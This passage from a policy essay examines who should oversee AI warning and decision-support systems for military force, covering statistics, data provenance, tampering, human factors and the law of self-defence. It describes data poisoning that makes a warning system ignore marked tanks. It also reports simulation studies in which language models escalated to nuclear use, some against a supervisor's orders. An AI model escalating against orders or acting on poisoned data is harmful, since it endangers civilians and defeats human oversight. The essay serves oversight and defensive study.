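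The argument is persuasive as applied to the people who decide. A technician who knows everything about the warning system still can't say whether a strike would end the threat or begin a longer war. Decision-makers' continued training in their own field is also important, because it guards against deskilling.

This applies only partly to overseers. A decision maker can trust that a system is reliable if someone competent has checked it, but the overseers are the people who are supposed to do that checking. A body of generals and intelligence chiefs who had taken a short course in AI would know roughly what the decision makers know, and would tend to miss what they miss. In the invented case, these members might well catch the missing field hospitals and the triple-counted order, but they would be much less likely to discover that the score was not a probability or that the new satellite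 images had distorted it.

Davis's objection to technicians still applies to an oversight body made up only of engineers. Engineers could establish that the system met its specification, but not that the specification made sense. For example, labelling the training data meant deciding which past events counted as "attacks", and whether a border skirmish belongs in the same category as an invasion is a military and political question. The body therefore needs domain experts as well as technical specialists with deep expertise, whereas Davis's decision makers could manage with a basic grasp of the technology.

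### What expertise cannot supply

Even the right experts can be useless in the wrong position. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, drew on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to define when a person overseeing an AI system is effective. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and set four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
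- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the person can choose a course of action and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their due.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list. They regard a competent person as someone who knows what to do and can do it, so competence makes the conditions easier to meet without being one of them. When they match factors to conditions, they credit domain expertise with improving knowledge of the situation and sometimes causal power, but not self-control or intentions. Their argument is conceptual, with no measurements to support it, and concerns individual overseers more than committees. It is still a useful check on the invented case.

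The body needs causal power, meaning that its actions can influence the outcome. If the statistician discovers that the score is not a probability only after ministers have ordered the strike, the discovery changes nothing. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for actions that only seem to influence a system, and their examples include settings where people by default ignore what the overseer does. For a tool that recommends university applicants, they think it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider. An advisory body has less power than that, so it has even more need to be heard before the decision.

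They define moral responsibility as meeting the first three conditions, which supports the view that advisers without power cannot bear proxy responsibility. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that when people take part in automated decisions, failures often come from technical design choices they do not control.

Epistemic access depends on permissions as well as education. A gifted statistician without a security clearance would see the figure of 0.85 but not the scores from earlier months, and could say little about either. Access also depends on the order in which people see information. Someone who has already read a machine's estimate tends to notice the evidence that agrees with it. According to Sterz and colleagues, making people think about a case for some time before their final decision partly counters this, but also makes them like the system less. Another option is to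 show them the output only after they have formed their own view. In the invented case, the intelligence member could read the evidence and write down an estimate before seeing the score. A large difference between the two would show the body what to examine more closely, though not which was wrong.

The self-control required of senior experts includes coping with lack of sleep and wandering attention. If a crisis lasts ten days, a body with only one statistician will eventually depend on that person when they are exhausted.

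Fitting intentions are the condition experts are most likely to think they already meet. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must choose the best job candidates and guard against unfair selection by the software. These duties can conflict when the only way to correct unfairness is to interview candidates who look weaker on paper. An official who bought the warning system and also sits on the oversight body faces a similar conflict, because finding a serious fault would mean admitting to a bad purchase.

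Requiring overseers to file a report justifying each override of a system may also discourage them from overriding it when they should. The body could reduce this pressure by requiring written reasons for endorsing a warning as well as for disputing one.

### What a later review has to reconstruct

Institutional learning happens when an organisation examines its past conduct and changes how it works as a result. In their brief for Erskine's collection, Erskine and Davis expect this learning to decline for several reasons. Information travels by new routes and bypasses the people who used to review it. Some steps in the decision become hidden. Deference to the software becomes part of routine, and because the software predicts from past data, it ties future plans to old patterns.

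Hidden steps are the main problem for a reviewer. Erskine and Davis warn that when the software is opaque, nobody can audit some of the steps leading to a decision. In the invented case, the file would show that the system produced 0.85 at a certain hour. A human analyst might have given reasons that a reviewer could compare with the evidence, but the file would contain none for the system's figure.

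A reviewer can still examine the inputs and outputs of the hidden step. If the ministry saved the exact version of the software and the data it received that night, an engineer can rerun the software without the new satellite images and see whether the score falls. This shows whether the score depended on those images, but not why the system weighted them as it did. An investigator can compare the raw output with the morning brief and find out who turned a score into a percentage. Both tasks depend on records that must be kept from before the crisis, so the reviewers should help write the record-keeping rules.

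Delay makes this harder. Britain's official inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq published its report in 2016, 13 years after the invasion. Paper records can survive that long, but a contractor may replace a model within months, and engineers could not rerun the old one without a saved copy.

The investigator also needs to understand how offices work. Erskine and Davis give the example of an organisation that shortens the time allotted for checking predictions, which can make the checks seem redundant or rule them out altogether. Someone looking only at the software would miss this fault, but a former civil servant might find it quickly by comparing the old timetable with the new one. They could also identify which office has the authority to restore the time. The state needs to make that change if it is to learn from the review.

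Deeks suggests that the review borrow from the procedures armed forces use to examine civilian casualties, and asks governments to be transparent about AI errors. An advantage of her model is that military officers already know how such reviews work. It would have to be extended to cover warnings that led to no attack, since there would be no casualties to trigger an inquiry.

### The objection from speed

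This checking takes time, which is the concern behind Osoba's scenario of slow procedures weakening deterrence. An adversary that expects the state to spend two days consulting a committee may conclude that it can seize a disputed island in one day.

Osoba does not conclude that governments should do without such procedures. His abstract for *AI Governance for Military Decision Making* proposes a minimal standard, adapted from private companies, that would combine technical know-how with cultivated judgement and encourage a culture of accountability. He presents the strategic effects as hypotheses. Kenneth Payne made a broader version of the objection at a policy dialogue at Wilton Park, according to an article in War on the Rocks. He argued that AI will shift the balance of power, and that the most responsible course may sometimes be not to regulate beyond what the law already requires.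 If an adversary gains a decisive advantage from AI, a state that holds itself to stricter standards could suffer badly as a result.

Finishing the technical work in peacetime answers much of this objection. The body can then find out how often attacks followed high scores, read the contract, find gaps in the data and settle what officials may use the output for, all without delaying an urgent decision. On the night of a warning, its technical members mainly need to establish whether anything has changed since the test and whether the present situation resembles the ones they tested. An integrator with a good log of changes could answer the first question within an hour.

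Early checks are also likely to be better than later ones. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* calls attempts to correct a system by overriding it in real time "structurally fragile", because human operators in a fast-moving situation have no better information than the system, are far less able to process it, and are subject to stress and bias. The argument concerns individual uses of force, where decisions are quicker than in a cabinet, but tired ministers and advisers have the same weaknesses.

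Preparation has limits because an adversary may behave in a crisis as it never has before, and a system trained on the past may then fail in a way that no earlier test revealed. Someone may also have corrupted the data since the test. The intelligence analyst, the officer and the diplomat mostly deal with questions about the present, so they have to be available at short notice and used to working quickly from incomplete evidence.

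How quickly a government needs to act depends on what it is deciding. If missiles have already landed, nobody has to ask whether the warning was sound, and the body does not need to be involved. In the invented case, however, ministers are considering a first strike based on a forecast, and an hour spent discovering that the forecast is wrong could prevent a war. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that judgement in war has always involved interpreting context and questioning assumptions, not just deciding quickly.

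A warning of an attack that would destroy the state's ability to respond is the hard case, because waiting could be fatal and so could striking on a false alarm. Governments can at least find out in advance how much time pressure their advisers can handle. Renic, in his brief for Erskine's collection, recommends virtual-reality exercises that shorten the time for deciding on force by different amounts to show how the quality of the decision changes. The oversight body's members could take part in their usual roles. If the diplomat stops asking about the neighbouring state's fears once the deadline falls below two hours, the government would know to reserve at least two hours for the body's deliberations.

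## What the technical members must be able to test

Sienknecht's list of members has a single entry for technology, and a minister could fill it with almost anyone with a computer science degree. The work requires at least five skills: statistics and model evaluation, data provenance, security against tampering, human factors, and systems engineering. People learn these in different places, and an expert in one may never have practised the others.

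### Statistics and the meaning of an alarm

A statistician, or a machine-learning specialist who evaluates models, tests how a system performs on cases its developers did not use to build it. They also check its calibration, meaning whether events it scores at 0.85 happen about 85 per cent of the time. Even if the score in the invented warning is not a probability, ministers could treat any score above a threshold, say 0.8, as an alarm, and the statistician can work out how much such an alarm should worry them.

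This takes three numbers. The base rate is how often an attack follows in weeks like this one, before anyone looks at the alarm. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the alarm catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of quiet weeks in which it goes off anyway. Suppose these are 2, 90 and 5 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, then gives:

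chance of attack after an alarm = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ [(detection rate × base rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

= (0.90 × 0.02) ÷ [(0.90 × 0.02) + (0.05 × 0.98)] = 0.018 ÷ 0.067 ≈ 0.27

Out of 1,000 weeks, 20 come before an attack, and the alarm goes off in 18 of them. It also goes off in 49 of the 980 quiet weeks. Of the 67 alarms, 18, or about 27 per cent, therefore come before an attack. A minister who read the score of 0.85 as an 85 per cent chance of attack would overestimate the danger more than threefold.

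A 27 per cent chance of attack is still over 13 times the base rate. It would justify putting forces on alert or sending another satellite over the depots. But it is a weak reason to destroy a neighbour's missile launchers when, on these numbers, the neighbour probably isn't about to attack.

The answer depends heavily on the base rate, even if the software performs equally well throughout:

| Base rate | Chance of attack after an alarm |
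|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 8% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 24% | 85% |

The statistician would also ask what the 5 per cent refers to. The invented system produces a score every six hours, or 28 a week. If the makers measured the 5 per cent per score and the errors were independent, a quiet week would have a 76 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Consecutive scores share most of their data, so the real figure would be lower, but the alarm could still be far less informative than it looked in the sales material.

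### Why the base rate stays uncertain

Wars are too rare for anyone to measure the base rate well. Suppose historians find 50 past weeks that resembled this one, and an attack followed one of them. The estimated base rate is then 2 per cent, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 10.7 per cent. With those two values in the formula, the chance of an attack after the same alarm ranges from 1 to 68 per cent.

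Going further back adds cases, but a crisis in 1965 involved different leaders and weapons, and perhaps different borders. Somebody also has to decide which weeks count as similar. The base rate will be tiny if the statistician includes every week since 1950, but it could be many times higher if they include only weeks when the neighbour had called up reservists. Statistics alone can't settle this choice, so the regional specialist should help make it.

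The detection rate has the same weakness. The neighbour may have attacked only once or twice in living memory, so developers have to test on other countries' wars or on simulated ones. Even if the system caught nine out of ten real attacks in a test, its true detection rate could be as low as about 55 per cent. Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, doubt that military AI can always be tested realistically before leaders have acted on it and experienced the consequences.

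Analysts can also count the same evidence twice. If they raise the base rate because tanks are moving, and then raise their estimate again because of an alarm that the same tanks set off, the estimate will be too high.

A statistician can therefore answer ministers most honestly by giving a range and the assumption that affects it most. They should also compare the system with analysts working without it. In her brief for Erskine's collection, Deeks advises states against replacing people with machines that are no more accurate, partly because an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's.

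### Where the data came from

Data provenance is the history of a dataset: who collected it, when and why, and who labelled it. A specialist in this area samples the training data and traces each sample to its source.

Assaad and Williams imagine a warning system much like the invented one. Some of its models look for departures from normal peacetime activity, and another tracks the adversary's movements using data collected and labelled for civilian purposes. This system would be least reliable in a real crisis. Assaad and Williams also point out that large technology companies outsource most labelling to workers in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines, who are unlikely to understand the nuances of a place they don't know. They cite Lavender, which Israel has used to identify targets in Gaza, as evidence that military developers are not always more careful.

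In the invented case, labellers might have marked photographs of a spring exercise as preparations for an attack because nobody told them about the exercise. The statistician would probably miss this error. If the test images came from the same labellers, the system would score well for reproducing their mistake.

The choice of test data can also mislead. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe a weapon whose training data covers many environments, including the tropics, but whose developers test it only in temperate Europe. As they adjust it to do better in those tests, it may get worse in the tropics. Their paper is mainly about weapons, but a warning system tuned on one region's crises could have the same problem.

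### Tampering

Deeks lists data poisoning, in which another state corrupts the data a system uses, as one way AI could cause a wrongful use of force. A security specialist examines who could alter the training data, software updates and live feeds, and then tries to alter them.

A successful attack of this kind may produce no visible fault. The neighbour could slip a few hundred doctored photographs into a public image collection, so that the system learns to treat any vehicle with a certain painted marking as civilian. The system would still pass every test, because no test image contains the marking. When the invading tanks carry the marking, the score would stay at 0.30. A third country that wanted a war could use a similar attack to raise the score.

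Ordinary statistical testing is poor protection against an attacker. It estimates how often a system fails on cases like those in the sample, whereas an attacker looks for a case the sample leaves out. The specialist also has to consider crude methods that need no access to the software, such as inflatable decoy tanks. For these, the specialist would rely on the intelligence analyst's knowledge of what the adversary has tried before.

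### How people use the output

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, would plant errors in the warning system's output, watch analysts use the system under time pressure, and count how many of the errors the analysts catch.

Assaad and Williams call the opposite of automation bias under-trust, meaning that people ignore a system even when it is right. The invented alarm could cause both. Because 49 of every 67 alarms are false, an analyst who has sat through several may start dismissing them, while a newcomer may fully believe the first one. A statistician who examined only the software would miss both problems.

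The usual remedy is to train people to trust a system only as far as it is reliable. Assaad and Williams doubt this would work for decisions to use force, because trainers would have to describe the relevant situations well enough to rehearse them. They are probably right about the crisis as a whole, since nobody can rehearse an unprecedented war. But analysts can practise smaller tasks that will come up in any crisis, such as reading a score correctly or noticing that a caveat has disappeared.

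Erskine recommends that designers build in reminders of a system's limits and avoid making it seem human. A human-factors specialist could test whether users still read those reminders after a month. Vold argues that familiar tools can become part of how their users think, so a change to a tool, or its sudden loss, may impair the user. That gives the body a reason to observe analysts again after each major update.

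### How the parts work together

A systems engineer examines the connections between sensors, software, networks and people. Writing from this perspective, Assaad and Williams define safety as freedom from harm or other undesirable outcomes, and they count an unnecessary resort to force as one. By this definition, a warning system can be unsafe even if every component works as its designers intended.

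They trace the danger to three kinds of complexity:

- **Interactive and nonlinear complexity:** the parts depend on each other, so one error can set off others, and the effects may appear far from the cause.
- **Software complexity:** a system that learns from data produces outputs that nobody can fully predict or explain.
- **Dynamic complexity:** AI spreads and changes faster than safety rules do, and it draws on data from many places and times.

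Delayed data is one of their more practical examples. Satellite images, rail records and translated intercepts reach a system at different speeds, so its picture of the present may combine information from different times. In the invented case, the neighbour might have ordered fuel on Monday and cancelled the order on Tuesday. If the second intercept is still waiting for a translator, the system will count fuel for an attack that the neighbour has called off, even though the sensors, the software and the translator have all worked normally.

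Assaad and Williams add that an AI system's unpredictability stays within the limits of its purpose and capabilities. This is much more reassuring for software that can only produce a score between 0 and 1 than for a chatbot, which can write a false intelligence report as easily as a summary of a true one.

The safety review that Assaad and Williams recommend can end in a decision not to use the system. They also consider complete testing impossible, so the reviewers need to know how much remaining risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that Cold War risk analyses, such as those for nuclear systems, established accepted limits that engineers still use for defence equipment, but that governments have not agreed on equivalents for AI. A systems engineer on the body could explain how a warning system might fail and how well its safeguards would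 contain the failure, but could not certify the system as safe enough without an agreed limit.

### Why one generalist is not enough

A good generalist could ask sensible opening questions in all five areas but would be less likely than a specialist to know when an answer was wrong, because each area has its own methods and assumptions. A statistician relies on future cases resembling past ones, whereas a security specialist assumes that an enemy is trying to make them different. Tracing the origins of photographs requires patience with archives and contracts, and an experiment on tired analysts requires training in psychology.

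The five skills need not require five people, because many statisticians know a good deal about data and many systems engineers understand security. But a government may struggle to find even a few people with these skills. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that militaries worldwide have expressed concern about lacking the AI expertise to update their doctrine and regulations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want AI researchers involved at every stage of regulation, but a researcher who builds models is not necessarily qualified in human factors or security.

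### Language models in simulated crises

A language model that drafts assessments or lists options has no single detection rate, so researchers have placed such models in simulated crises to see what they recommend. The technical members need to be able to judge these experiments and run their own on any model the government wants to use.

Much of this work began with two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as military or foreign-policy decision makers for invented nations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five showed statistically significant escalation at the start. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear action. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a crisis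 between the United States and China. They found that the models' responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario", though later papers sometimes omit the qualifier "can be".

In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models, including GPT-4o and o1. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes similar results, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders, and reports that stronger reasoning did not remove the problem.

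The 2026 experiments used newer models and more varied designs. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

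Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios also differed, so the deadlines may not fully explain the increase. His simulation also included random accidents that replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from these accidents, and Gemini deliberately chose the third.

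*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with multiple-choice questions. International relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team varied the wording and the country the model was advising. They asked every question five times with the answers in random order, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of responses, depending on the model, but recommended using them in fewer than 2 per cent.

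The results on consistency are probably more useful to an oversight body. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A supplier could therefore demonstrate a model once and get a restrained answer, even if the next run would have produced a nuclear threat. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini was both the most consistent model on escalation and the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

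The models' advice also varied by country. On average, they recommended a nuclear option in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some of the difference may be appropriate.

The language a model reasons in can change its decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a board-game scenario in which only their side had nuclear weapons and the opponent could not retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese runs. In a follow-up with an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Each percentage comes from only 30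 runs, but the differences are large.

All three of these 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. The model almost never recommended nuclear use in the multiple-choice test, used tactical nuclear weapons in about two-thirds of Payne's games, and launched in at least 93 per cent of Touchent's runs. These figures measure different things, and Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win and made launching the surest way to win. A supplier could still cite only the result that suited its sales pitch, and a member without experience in model evaluation might not know about the others.

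Models still escalated in tests after 2024, but the test designs differ too much to show whether newer models are safer. The clearest advance is in the testing, which now measures how answers vary with repetition, deadlines, countries and languages.

None of these experiments shows what would happen in a real cabinet. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), another simulation study, states that it does not claim language models behave like human leaders or states. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison, so their results can't show whether officials would have been more consistent. Their format also left out choices such as asking for more information, which may be the best response to an ambiguous warning. Most importantly, the models in these studies made or recommended decisions with no official to question them. A real system would also have its own instructions,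 documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each configuration separately.

The technical members could test the ministry's own system. They could give it an invented warning 50 times, change the order of the options, add a deadline, switch the language and describe the same events from the neighbouring country's side. If the system's advice changes even though the facts are the same, ministers should know that before they read any of its advice.

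### What suppliers must disclose

These tests depend on information that usually belongs to a company. At a minimum, the members need the training data, the test results, the system's known limits and notice of updates.

The technical members need samples of the training data, along with its sources, its dates and the instructions given to labellers. They also need test results for individual cases, because a system with an average accuracy of 95 per cent could still have missed both of the wars in the sample. They need to know the system's known limits, including the languages, regions and weather in which the developers saw it fail. They must be told about updates before they take effect, with enough time to repeat the tests and the right to keep the old version until the tests are finished. This matters especially for software that runs on the supplier's own computers, because the supplier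 can replace a model without the ministry doing anything.

Some of these ideas already have international support. Afina and Persi Paoli (2025), in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, note that the US-sponsored political declaration covers data sources, transparent documentation, rigorous testing throughout a system's life and safeguards against failure. But the declaration does not give an oversight body the right to see a company's files. The contractual terms that Deeks proposes could provide that right if they name the body as well as the defence department. Otherwise, the company's documents might reach only the department.

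Suppliers will probably object that their data and methods are trade secrets. Jensen and colleagues could not explain why the models they tested behaved differently, because the developers do not disclose their training data and procedures. A large defence ministry may be able to insist on inspecting the data and procedures under a confidentiality agreement, but a small country buying a commercial chatbot has much less bargaining power. Members who once worked for the supplier may know what to ask for, though their ties to it also create problems.

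If a supplier refuses to provide information about a system, the members can still measure how often it fails on their own questions. But they may not be able to tell whether it answered correctly through skill or because the question was in its training data. That uncertainty may be acceptable for translation, because a linguist can check the output against the original. If the system produces warnings that could start a war, however, the body should advise ministers not to rely on it until the supplier provides the missing information.

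## What the legal members must be able to judge

In the worked example, an alarm from the warning system meant a 27 per cent chance that the neighbour would attack. Someone has to advise ministers whether the state may lawfully strike first on such a chance, and few lawyers have worked on that question. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, observes that legal scholars have mostly studied the use of military AI during war, so a ministry looking for a legal expert on AI would most easily find a specialist in targeting.

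### Three kinds of legal expertise

The body needs someone who knows *jus ad bellum*, including how states have argued about it. Much of this law is customary, meaning it grows out of what states do and accept as lawful, so the text of the UN Charter is only a starting point. The rest comes largely from a few judgments of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states.

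The body also needs someone who knows the domestic law on who may authorise force. In Germany, where parliament normally has to approve a deployment, the government may act first in cases of imminent danger and seek approval afterwards. A machine's warning could therefore move the decision from parliament to the cabinet. In the United States, the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and generally to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. The Obama administration argued in 2011 that its air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities", partly because American troops faced little danger. A future government could make the same argument if its uncrewed submarines exchanged missiles with another state's. In her brief for Erskine's collection, Deeks urges senior leaders to give clear instructions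 on whether domestic law allows them to delegate the use of force to autonomous systems.

A lawyer who specialises in secrecy and evidence knows which members may see an intercepted message, whether the ally that supplied it has to agree, how long officials must keep the software's logs, and what a court could demand later. This lawyer should also know what proof an international court expects. When Iran sued the United States over attacks on Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had not produced enough evidence that the platforms were military targets.

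An expert in targeting may lack all of this knowledge. The law of targeting, as Assaad and Dorsey (2025) describe it in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, covers telling military targets from civilian ones, taking precautions to spare civilians, weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage, and reviewing new weapons. A strike can satisfy all of these rules and still be illegal because the state had no right to use force. Conversely, according to Roscini, the law of self-defence might permit a strike on a civilian business that finances the aggressor's war, if the strike was essential to stopping the attack, but the law of targeting would still forbid it.

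### Armed attack

Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, gave an early account of how software could be used in each legal test for self-defence. They expected governments to use it to judge whether an attack was coming, whether force was necessary and how much force would be proportionate. For each test, ministers may be tempted to accept the software's output in place of the fact the law requires.

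The legal members must first be able to judge whether the facts amount to an armed attack. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the ICJ held that a use of force is an armed attack only if its scale and effects are serious enough. The United States disagrees and regards any unlawful use of force as an armed attack.

If the developers of the hypothetical warning system labelled minor border skirmishes as attacks, it may predict events that, in the ICJ's view, give no right of self-defence. Deeks and colleagues expect states to train such software on historical examples that suit their own approach to the law. A country that buys a warning system from an American company could therefore adopt the American view of what counts as an armed attack without noticing. The legal member should read the labelling instructions as well as the output.

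The state also has to know who attacked it. South Korea took weeks to attribute the sinking of one of its warships to North Korea. Deeks and colleagues describe how an attacker could launch a cyber operation from a third country's systems and add forged videos and communications, so that the victim's software attributes the attack to that country. If software attributes an attack to a state because the malicious code resembles that state's earlier code, the lawyer has to ask whether someone planted the resemblance.

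### Imminence

Lawyers disagree most about attacks that have not yet begun. Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and some read this to mean that a state must wait for the attack to start. Others accept anticipatory self-defence against an imminent attack. They usually cite a letter by the American secretary of state Daniel Webster about the *Caroline*, a steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837. Webster wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

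Some lawyers would allow a state to act at its last feasible chance to stop an attack, even if the attack is further off. They apply this mainly to cyber operations and weapons of mass destruction. A few would go further and permit force against a specific and serious threat that is not yet imminent. Roscini finds no basis for such preventive force in the Charter or in the general practice of states. He considers even anticipatory self-defence debatable, and would allow it only if the attack is unavoidable and too close to leave time for alternatives.

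| Reading of the law | What the state must show | What the invented alarm could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The attack must have begun | An attack is under way | Nothing, because it is only a forecast |
| The attack must be imminent | The attack is unavoidable and leaves no time for alternatives | Very little, because a 27 per cent chance is far from unavoidable and a week may leave time to talk |
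| The state must be in its last window for action | An attack is coming and this is the last chance to stop it | Some evidence that an attack may be coming, but none about when the chance to stop it will pass |
| A serious threat is enough | A specific danger could grow into an attack | Some support for a claim that most states would probably reject |

The system's makers chose the seven-day period, and it has no legal significance. A minister who hears that the software has detected an "imminent attack" might easily assume that the period is a legal standard.

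State practice does not settle the disagreement. Israel described its 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor as anticipatory self-defence, but the Security Council unanimously condemned it, as the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* recounts. In 2025 Israel attacked Iran and claimed to be acting pre-emptively against Iran's nuclear programme. Dawn's *The use of force and international law* (2025) discusses this claim alongside recent self-defence claims by Russia and India, and calls the scope of the right "highly contested". A legal member who presents one reading of imminence as settled law would mislead ministers, even if the reading is a good one.

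### Necessity and proportionality

Force is necessary only if the state has no other reasonable way to protect itself. Roscini's list of alternatives includes negotiation, sanctions, law enforcement and, against a cyber attack, defences that stop short of force. A state need not have tried them, but it must have good reason to expect them to fail.

Software could make force seem necessary by underestimating the chance that talks would succeed. A simulation might put that chance at 5 per cent because it was trained on crises in which governments began talking too late, or because it left out the option of sending a private message through a third country. The lawyer should ask which alternatives the simulation included and whether the diplomat on the body agrees with the estimate.

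Delayed data can also make force look necessary after the danger has passed. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ found American measures unnecessary because they began months after El Salvador's government had repulsed the rebel offensive they were meant to counter. The right of self-defence is also suspended while the Security Council takes effective measures, and a system that tracks only the movement of trains and tanks would not detect a Council vote.

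Proportionality limits how far the response may go. Some lawyers compare the size of the response with the size of the attack. The ICJ seemed to do this in the Oil Platforms case, where it found that destroying two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft would be disproportionate to the mining of one American warship that did not sink. Most scholars, including Roscini, compare the response with what the state needs to do to stop the attack.

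Targeting software can estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, and ministers may take a low figure as proof that the strike is proportionate. But the figure covers one strike, while the proportionality test for resorting to force covers the whole response, including its duration and geographic reach. The ICJ found that Uganda had responded disproportionately to a series of cross-border attacks when it seized towns and airports in the Congo hundreds of kilometres from its own border. If only a neighbour's launchers near the frontier are preparing to fire, a plan to destroy every launcher in that country could fail the test even if it killed nobody.

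Deeks and colleagues thought that software that could assess proportionality might be only a matter of time, because the task resembles the damage estimates that armed forces already make. Roscini doubts that programmers could turn necessity or proportionality into code, since both are abstract and depend heavily on context. Software will probably get better at predicting damage, but somebody still has to decide which aims count as defensive, and the amount of damage the law permits depends on that decision.

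### When a mistake breaks the law

Suppose the government destroys the launchers and then learns that the neighbour's tanks were on exercise. Deeks analyses the legal consequences in some detail, though she calls her conclusions tentative because so few states and scholars have addressed the question.

The law may impose strict liability, so that a state breaks the law whenever it uses force against someone who was not attacking, however careful it was. Or it may excuse a mistake that is honest and objectively reasonable. A mistake is honest if the ministers really believed the warning, and objectively reasonable if a careful government with the same information could have believed it too. Ministers who relied on an untested system would therefore fail the test of reasonableness, even if they were sincere.

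Deeks thinks states are more likely to accept the reasonableness standard, and it has some support in practice. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking fighter. The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for such a mistake, and several states, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, seemed to agree.

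However, Marko Milanovic, on whose work Deeks mainly relies, tentatively limits this excuse to on-the-spot reactions, made with no time to deliberate. The crew of the *Vincennes* had only minutes, but the ministers in the invented case meet at noon, wait until evening for advice and then choose to strike first, so the excuse may not cover them. Deeks presumes the excuse would apply to decision-support software as well as to autonomous weapons, but a legal member should be wary of promising ministers its protection when they have had hours to deliberate.

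Other writers give even less weight to a state's good intentions. Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, describes state responsibility as objective, meaning that it does not require proof of intent or fault. This is compatible with Deeks's account, because under the general rules on responsibility, how careful a state must be depends on the specific rule at issue, such as the ban on force. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) argues that AI is reinforcing a shift in the law from intentions towards effects, since opaque systems make it hard to establish what a state intended or knew. If that view prevails, careful testing will still help to prevent a wrongful war, but it may be a weak defence afterwards.

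Deeks applies the reasonableness standard to accidents involving armed underwater vehicles. In one, the vehicles mistake two foreign warships on lawful passage for attackers and sink them. She would require the state that owned the vehicles to prove that it had trained and tested them carefully. In another, a hostile state corrupts the vehicles' training data, and they fire on a third country's cruise ship and naval base. If the corruption happened before the owner tested them, the owner is probably responsible, because good tests would have revealed it. If it happened afterwards and the owner's security was reasonable, the owner may have a defence.

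That defence might be *force majeure*, which excuses a state when an unforeseen event or irresistible force beyond its control makes it impossible to comply with the law. A state that assumed the risk cannot use this defence. Deeks therefore doubts that it would help two states whose vehicles misread each other and begin shooting, because such encounters are now foreseeable.

Deeks also lists what a reasonable government would do before deployment. It would use enough good data, test the system in realistic conditions and review its legality. Because the technology is new and the consequences of error are grave, the government would also demand very high confidence in the system's performance, have friendly hackers attack the system, and run it against an opposing AI system. If states think these extra checks go beyond what is reasonable, she wants them to consider a stricter "abundance of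 caution" standard that includes the checks.

### Records a legal member should demand

A government that was careful but kept no records could not carry the burden of proof that Deeks would place on it. Lawyers should also judge a mistake by the information available at the time, so the records have to show what officials knew on the day. The legal member can derive a list from the tests above:

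| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Test results, the accuracy the ministry required, and who accepted the results | Whether officials had good reason to trust the system |
| Dates of data deliveries, tests and updates | Whether an error or attacker got in before or after testing |
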